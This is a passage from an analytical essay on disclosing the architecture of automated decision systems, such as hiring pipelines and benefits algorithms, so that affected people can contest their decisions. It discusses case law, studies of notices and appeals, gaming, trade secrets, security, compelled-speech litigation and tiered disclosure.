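| Incorrect data | The bank's file contains a debt that the applicant has paid | Which data the system uses, and where it comes from |
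| Relevant evidence that the system ignored | A student accused of cheating has dated drafts of the essay | Which kinds of evidence the system never considers |
| Disagreement among equally good models | 30 of 100 comparable models would have accepted the applicant | Very little |

Letting people check their own data may be a simpler way to catch errors in it than describing the system. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. An explanation would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. They suggest that the bank show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct. An employer could similarly show applicants the parsed fields before they submit an application, which would catch most parsing errors without describing the pipeline. But such checks wouldn't have helped in Robodebt,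 where the annual totals were correct, and they wouldn't reveal a mistake in a summary that the language model writes later.

A list of inputs is most useful for finding evidence that the system ignored. Applicants who read that the scoring model uses only job titles, dates and licences know that their portfolio played no part in the ranking, and can send it to whoever hears the appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, if predictions make the best possible use of the available evidence, adding more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, applicants still have to persuade someone that the new evidence is relevant.

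A less familiar reason to contest a decision is that models that perform about equally well overall can disagree about it. A developer could usually have trained many such models on the same data, differing only in minor or arbitrary choices such as a random starting number. Suppose 70 of 100 such models reject an applicant and 30 accept. At least 30 of them must be wrong, whether or not the applicant should have been accepted. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person, which is a good reason for someone to look at the application again. The applicant can't work this out from a list of steps, and a small employer that bought its model couldn't either. The supplier would have to train the other models and report the result.

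In a comment, Thornhill asks Colorado to have notices separate the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on that output. In the hiring example, an applicant scored 41 because the model found no licence, but the employer rejected them because it had decided to pass only 200 people. The applicant can dispute the missing licence by providing a copy, but they can only argue against the 200-person limit, because it is a policy. Thornhill also distinguishes correcting a fact from disputing an inference. An employer may have the right dates for a gap in someone's career and still be wrong to conclude that they are unreliable.

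Huang and Grote analyze only fully automated decisions, because someone who contests a decision made by a human with a model's help must also understand how the human used its recommendation. A recruiter, for example, can misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one.

### Explanations and evidence in court

Stewart examined how much explanations and evidence mattered in 168 legal disputes from 2012 to 2025 over algorithmic decisions in areas such as jobs, credit, housing and government benefits. A case counted as successful if it ended in a judgment for the person affected, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Stewart also recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs and outputs, and how well the organisation had explained its decision.

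Of the 120 disputes that had ended, challengers with at least some evidence won 101 out of 109 (93%), while those without any won 1 out of 11 (9%). Challengers with evidence won at almost the same rate, between 92% and 94%, whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. In the four cases where people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, they lost.

These figures don't show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and people whose evidence turns out to be weak may drop the case. Stewart acknowledges these problems. Stewart also coded every case alone, the group without evidence is very small, and two of the paper's tables differ slightly on how many people in that group lost. The study is more useful as a description of how successful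 challenges worked. In one, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission showed that the tutoring company iTutorGroup's software had filtered out older applicants. The Commission could show this because it was able to compare results across many people.

Evidence isn't always enough to win a challenge, either. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had examined the algorithms closely but lost because US law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

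A description of the architecture is closer to an explanation than to evidence, because the organisation writes it and the applicant can't verify it. Judging by Stewart's figures, the description alone would do little to help an applicant contest a decision. It is mainly useful for showing applicants which evidence to ask for, such as the summary that the recruiter read.

### What people do with the notices they already get

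The EU's Digital Services Act comes close to a large-scale trial of notices about automation. When an online platform removes or restricts a post, it must send the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation to find the post or decide what to do with it, and that explains how to challenge the decision. The user can complain to the platform, which must not settle the complaint by automation alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body.

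Platforms also send these statements to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci studied 353 million statements submitted by eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. They found that a notable share were inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies, so users can't always rely on the information about automation in a statement.

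According to the European Commission, users have challenged well over 100 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms have reversed roughly three in ten. These reversals show that an accessible appeal route can correct mistakes. They don't show that disclosing the use of automation led anyone to appeal, because the law requires that information in every relevant statement, so there is no group of users without it to compare.

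Americans appeal health-insurance denials much less often than the success rate of appeals would seem to justify. The health policy organisation KFF found that people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the denials that were appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance programme for older people, insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

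The appeal model may explain why the two rates differ. A patient whose insurer refuses a treatment in advance may have to go without it, so B is large, and a doctor who wants to provide the treatment can take on much of c. A patient whose claim is denied after treatment often faces only a bill. The people who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't, so 81.7% is too high an estimate for the rest. But even if only a quarter of the remaining 2.8 million refusals would have been overturned on appeal, that would be about 700,000. Some of these patients may have underestimated their chances, and better information could correct that. Others may have been too ill or too busy to appeal, and a description of the insurer's software would not have helped them.

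#### New York City's hiring law

Even when a law requires disclosure, the people affected may not receive it. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias and to tell candidates about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

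The other employers may have complied with the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Some employers may also have emailed notices, which the students would not have seen because they didn't apply for jobs.

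The documents that did exist were of little use to applicants. The students often searched 17 or more pages without success, and none of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. Some employers and auditors had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so an applicant who wanted to contest an earlier rejection could no longer find the audit that applied to it.

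Enforcement depends on complaints, but an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to complain. Applicants also can't sue under the law themselves. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and criticised its handling of complaints and its compliance reviews. The city had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies.

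A duty to inform people may also give them no right they can enforce. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) contrasts duties that bind an agency with rights that a person can invoke. North Carolina's guidance directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. The US federal government's 2025 rules for its own AI kept the option to appeal but dropped the notice requirement, so people may be entitled to appeal against a system they don't know exists.

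### Disability care in Arkansas and Idaho

People in two American states overturned automated decisions that had cut their care, but only after lawyers obtained far more information than a notice provides.

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people live at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of care they needed. The state then switched to an algorithm. Nurses still asked questions, but the algorithm used the answers to sort people into groups, and the group determined the hours. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), in The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. The new system cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her couldn't explain why.

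Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, began to hear from other people with similar cuts to their care. He compared their assessments and found absurd entries, including one in which the assessor had recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. Small differences in a few answers could change someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

The worst errors emerged only during the litigation. The software supplier had used a version of the algorithm that didn't properly account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, usually by reducing their hours. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the system because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change.

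If the state had described the steps to Dobbs, for example by writing "your nurse records your answers, and software sets your hours", she would have known not to waste effort on persuading the nurse, and could have asked for a copy of the answers. But the description would not have revealed the coding errors. The state believed that its software took these conditions into account properly, so an honest description would have repeated the mistake. To find the errors, someone had to compare the program with the method it was supposed to follow.

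In about 2011, Idaho cut the budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities who received care through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some budgets fell by 20% or 30%. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials called the formula a trade secret. The ACLU sued, and a court ordered the state to hand it over.

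The formula turned out to be a spreadsheet. Jay Stanley's *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017) explains that the state built it from past records but discarded about two thirds of them because of errors and gaps. Experts found further statistical flaws. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the recipients' right to due process. The case covered about 4,000 people, none of whom could have found the missing records by checking their own file, because the problem was in other people's data.

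### Who uses the information

In both states, the people affected noticed the harm, but lawyers found its cause. Stewart's cases follow the same pattern. Government agencies and well-funded public-interest groups had obtained evidence in all 85 of their concluded disputes, while private lawyers sometimes had to proceed without it. Excluding the platform cases, private lawyers won all 17 disputes in which they had evidence and 1 of the 8 in which they didn't.

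Cost explains much of the difference. Suppose an expert charges €20,000 to prove that a parser is faulty, and each victim has a 40% chance of winning €1,000. No individual would spend that much for an expected gain of €400. If the same parser has harmed 300 people at 50 employers, their combined expected gain is €120,000, and a union or legal charity could reasonably pay for the expert. The union or charity would first have to know that the employers use the same parser, which is another reason to name the component models.

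Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds. She argues that people should have access to free experts and advocates, because they have other things to do than study the rules of every institution they deal with. Such an adviser could also collect complaints from many people and notice patterns. She cites Indiana, where welfare claimants used to phone a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. After the state automated the process, they received a notice that read "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. Huang and Grote also want caseworkers, who would know what to ask a model. Behm knew about his own illness, but someone with legal knowledge had to connect it with the test.

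Advisers still depend on people coming forward. Dobbs knew that she had lost 24 hours of care a week and had reason to look for help, but the victim of a parsing error may see only an ordinary rejection. Legal Aid of Arkansas could start from a list of angry clients, while a union investigating the parser might have to start from the employers' descriptions of their systems and then ask its members to request their data.

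## Gaming, trade secrets, security and cost

An employer may refuse to publish the description a union would start from, on the ground that applicants would use it to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg report in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that New York City's school officials give a similar reason for not telling parents how the city's algorithm assigns pupils to schools, and that the officials also claim trade secrecy.

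### What makes a system easy to game

Cofone and Strandburg, who are law professors, call behaviour gaming only if it makes people look more eligible than they are. An applicant who claims a forklift licence they don't hold is gaming the system. One who takes the course and gets the licence is not, and neither is one who corrects a date that the parser misread. A disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold together:

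1. The system measures something only loosely connected to what the organisation wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns a feature that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than a favourable decision is worth.
4. The change improves their result without making them more suitable.

In one of their examples, a charity wants committed staff and screens applicants by their volunteer work. Anyone who wants the job can volunteer for a single ten-hour stint, but hardly anyone will do ten hours a week for five years, or 2,600 unpaid hours, just to fake commitment. Because few uncommitted applicants would meet the longer requirement, it is both harder to game and more accurate.

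An accurate measure can stop working if people can change the correlation it depends on. For example, police who know that only gang members use a certain hideout can identify members by watching who goes in, until the gang finds out and moves.

An applicant can't change most of the architecture, so most of it fails the second condition. Some items are riskier than others:

| Item | Could an applicant exploit it? |
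|---|---|
| The order of the steps | Rarely, because the employer sets it |
| The cut-off at 200th place | Hardly, since everyone already wants to rank as high as possible |
| The recruiter reads only a summary | A little, by putting the main qualifications first, which honest applicants can do too |
| The name and version of a model | Sometimes, because a coaching firm could rent the same model and try out CVs on it |
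| The data fields that the model scores | It depends: a job title is easy to inflate, a licence number easy to check |
| The weight of each field, or a list of keywords | Often |
| Claims that nobody verifies | Yes |

Unverified claims are the hardest case, because knowing which checks never happen helps honest applicants as well as dishonest ones. But an employer can tell the 800 applicants that nobody read their applications without revealing that it never phones the licensing body. It can also describe the architecture without disclosing the weights and keywords, which are inside the scoring model.

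Secrecy can also make a system less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg cite two formal results on this. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of a secret system minus that of a published one, when the designer has allowed for gaming. They give conditions under which the secret system is less accurate.

Secrecy can do harm because people who don't know a rule have to guess it. Suppose anyone who scores 60 on a test without cramming can do the job, but cramming can add ten points, so the employer sets the pass mark at 70. If it publishes the mark, capable applicants cram and pass, while someone who would score 55 without cramming reaches only 65 and fails. If it keeps the mark secret, a capable applicant who would score 60 and thinks that is enough will not cram and will fail.

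Qiaochu Wang and colleagues (2022) modelled a firm that relies partly on features that are only correlated with ability. Once the firm publishes its algorithm, people can imitate those features, so capable people have a reason to invest in something that others would find harder to acquire. This can improve the firm's predictions, even when the features are very easy to imitate. But applicants aren't always better off, because they may have to make the extra effort themselves. Both papers show that gaming doesn't always make transparency harmful, but mathematical models can't show how often real employers would benefit.

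### Deployers' own reasons for secrecy

A deployer that warns about gaming may also have something to hide. Cofone and Strandburg analyse this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone (the principal) relies on another person (the agent) whose work they can't easily observe. For example, a builder might save money on a house's foundations, and the homeowner can't easily check.

In their account, the public is the principal, and the organisations that design and use decision systems are its agents. This is easy to accept for a benefits agency. They extend it to private employers and lenders because the law gives these organisations duties that serve the public, such as not discriminating. An employer might object that it hires for its own benefit, but the public still has an interest in whether it carries out those duties, and their argument depends on little more than that.

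Such agents can fail the public without anyone noticing. An employer with plenty of good applicants loses little when its software rejects some of them, so it has little reason to pay for a better parser. It may also spend too much on preventing mistakes that people would blame it for, and too little on preventing others. Automation doesn't remove these incentives, because people still choose the data and the goals. For example, Amazon trained a CV-screening model that systematically disadvantaged women because the company's own hiring records, used as training data, reflected past bias.

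The deployer decides what to disclose, but it also faces the embarrassment and legal risk of disclosure, while most of the benefit goes to others. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that deployers will tend to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure, even when those dangers are real, and that the decision should not be left to them.

### Testing a claim of secrecy against the errors

Their test is the system's *error profile*, which is how often it makes each kind of mistake about each group of people. A false positive is a favourable decision the person didn't deserve, and a false negative is an unfavourable decision about someone who deserved a favourable one.

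Suppose experts read all 1,000 applications in the hiring example and decide which 200 should have passed the cut-off. They compare their list with the scoring model's:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved to pass and passed | 108 | 42 | 150 |
| Passed undeservedly (false positives) | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Rejected undeservedly (false negatives) | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Deserved rejection and got it | 438 | 312 | 750 |
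| All applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The model misclassifies similar shares of men (9%) and women (11.5%), but among those who deserved to pass, it rejects 10% of the men (12 of 120) and 48% of the women (38 of 80).

Cofone and Strandburg consider this pattern strong evidence of a principal-agent problem. They would presume that the employer must disclose more unless it can justify the difference. The employer can safely publish the table itself, since nobody could fake a CV or copy the model just by learning that it wrongly rejected 38 women.

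They reach different verdicts depending on how good the system is:

| Error profile | If the deployer fears gaming | If it claims a trade secret | What it should disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality: few errors of either kind, in every group | Usually unconvincing, unless people could easily break the link | The strongest case, though not for unlimited secrecy | Nearly everything if no commercial interest is at stake; otherwise enough to help later improvement |
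| Low quality: many errors of both kinds | Unconvincing, because many who adapt may be correcting a mistake | Very weak, because there is little worth copying | Extensive detail, to the public and to competitors |
| Moderate quality, with balanced errors | Possible, but the deployer must explain why gaming is likelier than correction | Doubtful without specific reasons | As far as possible, the parts that people can't game |
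| Moderate quality, with lopsided or unequal errors | Suspicious if the system already passes many people undeservedly | Usually outweighed by the need to improve the system | A justification, and failing that more detail, with the gameable parts going to an oversight body |

The employer in the example would struggle to cite gaming as a reason not to disclose. Its model already passes 42 men who didn't deserve to pass, so preventing undeserved passes is evidently not the employer's priority.

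A deployer can have a good reason to use a low-quality method. A lottery or a simple age limit may be fair where a more accurate method would cost too much, but the deployer should then be able to say so. A deployer can also have a good reason to accept more errors of one kind than another. Wrongly refusing food aid to a hungry family does more harm than wrongly granting it, so a welfare agency should prefer to err by granting aid.

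#### Where the test is weak

Cofone and Strandburg see no general reason to expect more gaming than error correction when the two kinds of error are balanced. In hiring, there often is such a reason. The example has 50 errors of each kind, but 750 people could gain by cheating and only 50 by correcting a mistake. For the effects to balance, a wrongly rejected applicant would have to be 15 times as likely to succeed as someone trying to cheat. That is plausible for a licence, since its holder can send a copy while anyone else would have to forge one, but not for a keyword that anybody can type. The kind of feature therefore matters at least as much as the balance of errors.

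The counts are also hard to obtain, because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Cofone and Strandburg suggest getting them from a closer review of a sample or from the data used to test the model, and would treat a deployer's failure to produce any figures as a warning sign. The sample has to be fairly large. Reading 20 rejected CVs from each sex would find, on average, about 2 women and 0.5 men who deserved to pass, too few to show a pattern. Reading 150 from each would find about 16 women and 4 men, but would take 50 hours at ten minutes per CV.

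The boundaries between high, moderate and low quality are also a matter of judgement. Someone other than the deployer must set them, because a deployer that wants to keep its secrets has an incentive to rate its own system as high quality.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The items an employer might disclose differ greatly in this respect.

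Model weights are the most valuable trade secret in these systems, and affected people don't need them. The order of the steps has very little value as a secret, because most buyers of such software would arrange the steps in much the same way.

Keeping a supplier's name secret has some commercial value, since rivals who knew it could approach the employer with a better offer. But this value comes from making products harder to compare rather than from any invention. A competitor could learn almost nothing from one applicant's score, though thousands of scores with the matching CVs might help it imitate the model.

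Cofone and Strandburg argue that secrecy about decision systems is justified only where developers need it to recover their investment. Competitors can normally study a rival's product or invent the same thing independently, which limits how long a secret lasts. Both are harder with decision systems, because the results are scattered among thousands of people and the deployer may hold the only relevant data, often collected cheaply in the course of other business. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the developer needs.

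Buyers also struggle to judge the quality of these systems, even after using them, so secrecy may lead them to choose worse products. When a public body commissions a system, the contract has already paid for the invention, so the case for secrecy is weaker than when the body buys a product that the supplier also sells to others.

#### Data sources and scores in Colorado

In its comments on Colorado's October draft, the US Chamber of Commerce objected to requiring deployers to name each source of personal data. It called the requirement "operationally infeasible" for deployers with many suppliers and said that tracing every source could create fraud, security or trade-secret risks. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose only categories of sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies" or "public records". Failing that, it asked that they name only their direct suppliers.

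A category would often be useless to an applicant. Someone with a false criminal record needs to know which company holds it, because correcting it at one agency may not correct it at another. Disclosing categories alone is also hard to reconcile with the act, which lists "sources" separately from "types" and "categories". The Chamber's fallback is more reasonable, because an employer may not know where a data broker got its information. The applicant would then have to ask the broker, and some would give up.

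Crenshaw also argues that people should be told what kinds of data went into a score but not the score itself, because competitors or fraudsters might use scores to work out how a model functions. Employers could reduce this risk by giving applicants a range instead of an exact figure. Applicants could still judge whether a small parsing error might have cost them their place, which is plausible if they ranked between 200th and 220th but unlikely if they ranked below 700th.

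The Chamber also asked Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed rules written by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because they exercise no discretion. This exclusion would leave a serious gap. Robodebt's averaging followed fixed rules, so there would have been a good case for excluding it.

Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. The Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay joined EPIC's complaint about evasion, which EPIC also made at the 26 October hearing.

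### Security

Details about a system's components can help attackers as well as applicants. Researchers regularly publish weaknesses in widely used software, and attackers may be able to tell from an exact version number that an organisation hasn't yet fixed one.

Security engineers have long held that a system should remain safe even if an enemy knows its design, a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for ciphers in 1883. If an employer's only protection is that nobody knows what software it uses, keeping the software secret won't fix the weakness, though it can delay an attack while a repair is under way.

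The facts that help applicants most are generally of little use to attackers. For example, an attacker gains very little from learning that a recruiter read only a summary. Exact versions, settings and descriptions of safeguards are more sensitive, and few applicants would use them. Employers could therefore give these details to regulators and auditors, who can keep them confidential.

Colorado's August draft doesn't make this distinction for version numbers, because it requires them on a public web page. An employer could reduce the risk by giving the current version number only to rejected applicants who ask, then publishing it after replacing that version. Someone could apply for a job just to get the number, but that takes longer than reading a web page and leaves a record.

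### Compelled speech

In the United States, companies can also argue that a duty to disclose violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make them speak. The AI company xAI is using this argument against California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains.

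xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed that the state was taking its property and compelling its speech. On 4 March 2026 a federal district court refused to block the law while the case continues, a decision that AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* describes as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

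PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains the court's reasoning. The court accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't identified its own specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. xAI came closest to winning on its free speech claim. It wanted strict scrutiny, under which few laws survive, but the court treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied a less demanding test.

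On 18 November the company, now called SpaceXAI, asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to reverse the decision. The court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws. Although it defends free speech, the Knight First Amendment Institute supports California. In a brief described in *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

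Architecture disclosure would probably be easier to defend than AB 2013, because a notice such as "No employee read your application" gives applicants a plain fact about their own transaction. A requirement that employers call their software unfair would be much more vulnerable, since it would force them to express an opinion.

xAI's other suit, filed on 9 April 2026, challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law. The company argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, but it relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and objected to the law's rules on discrimination, not to compelled speech.

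The order suspending enforcement dates from 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that all three parties had asked for it, partly because legislators might soon change the law. According to Staney, the order still applies, but it predates the new act, so a court might decide it covers only the old one.

### Cost

Crenshaw complains that Colorado never published an estimate of what its rules would cost businesses, and asks for one and at least twelve months to comply. The state adopted the final rules about six weeks before they take effect. Technology and banking groups also objected to the short timetable, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. The objection is reasonable, since an employer may have to renegotiate contracts before suppliers will tell it how their tools work. The Attorney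 General's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's price. These figures are forecasts and cover all of a provider's duties, so they are a poor guide to what a deployer would pay to describe its pipeline.

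Describing a system costs much more per applicant when few people apply. If an employer needs 40 hours to write its description, at €50 an hour, the €2,000 total comes to €2 per applicant for 1,000 applicants, but €100 for 20. Suppliers could reduce the burden on small employers by writing one description of their product for all customers. Each employer would then only have to add its cut-off, its checks and the order of its steps.

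Disclosing a system's architecture would cost far less than tracing the origin of every piece of data. An employer that needs weeks to find out what its own pipeline does also benefits from the work, because it couldn't have corrected a faulty step without that knowledge.

### Notices that nobody reads

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure usually fails. Lawmakers like it because it looks cheap and offends few people, but overestimate how much people want to read and can understand. Each notice may seem reasonable alone, but it competes with all the others for people's attention.

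There is good evidence that people ignore the fine print. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. If rejected applicants behaved the same way, only one or two of the 980 would open a linked description of the pipeline.

Applicants have more reason to read disclosures than shoppers do, because they have already been rejected. Employers can also put the most important sentence in the rejection email, so applicants can read it without clicking a link. None of this helps if every email grows to three pages, so a duty to disclose should limit length as well as set a minimum.

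Disclosure can also shift responsibility to the reader. An employer might write "our parser sometimes makes mistakes, so please check your data" instead of fixing the parser. If 1,000 applicants each spent three minutes checking, they would do 50 hours of unpaid work. An employee who spent a minute on each CV could do the same job in about 17 hours.

A warning may even make the person who gives it behave worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised failed to discount it enough. Employers are in a different position from advisers, but they could similarly feel that applicants they had warned had only themselves to blame. Lawmakers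 can counter this by making clear in law that disclosure doesn't excuse a faulty decision.

### Disclosure by audience

Most of these objections are strongest against giving everyone everything. Deployers can meet much of their force by giving different readers different amounts of detail:

| Audience | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Every affected person | A few sentences on the main steps, what AI decided and what a person looked at | With the decision |
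| Affected people who ask, and their advisers | Their own data and summary, a score or range, and the products and versions used | Within a fixed period |
| The general public | A dated description of the pipeline and its error rates by group | At all times |
| Regulators and independent auditors | Full documentation, including settings, test data and safeguards | On demand |

Cofone and Strandburg favour a similar arrangement. They regard disclosure to the public as the "gold standard" and add disclosure to other audiences where public detail would be risky or too technical. They would also allow disclosure in stages, with more demanded if the error profile looks suspicious. In a lawsuit, a judge can let one side's lawyers and experts see a secret while forbidding them to pass it on.

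A brief description can't replace an audit. An employer may truthfully write that its model "applies fairness constraints", but only someone with access to the training data could find that it consists mostly of records of male staff.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the public has to rely on people it can't check. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Vienna court considered showing the company's secrets only to an authority or a judge. It noted that CK might then not be able to check the explanation she received, according to the Advocate General's opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union.

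Authorities may also fail to act, or lack the expertise to understand what they receive. Vienna's city council in CK's case, Australia's Ombudsman in Robodebt and New York City with its hiring law all missed problems that others later found. An auditor paid by the deployer also has a reason to be lenient.

Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that each intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem. They suggest paying attention to who funds auditors, and perhaps giving unions and other representatives a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent. A union's expert could then inspect the scoring model under a confidentiality agreement even if the regulator did nothing. But if the expert found the fault, the agreement might prevent the union from describing it to its members.
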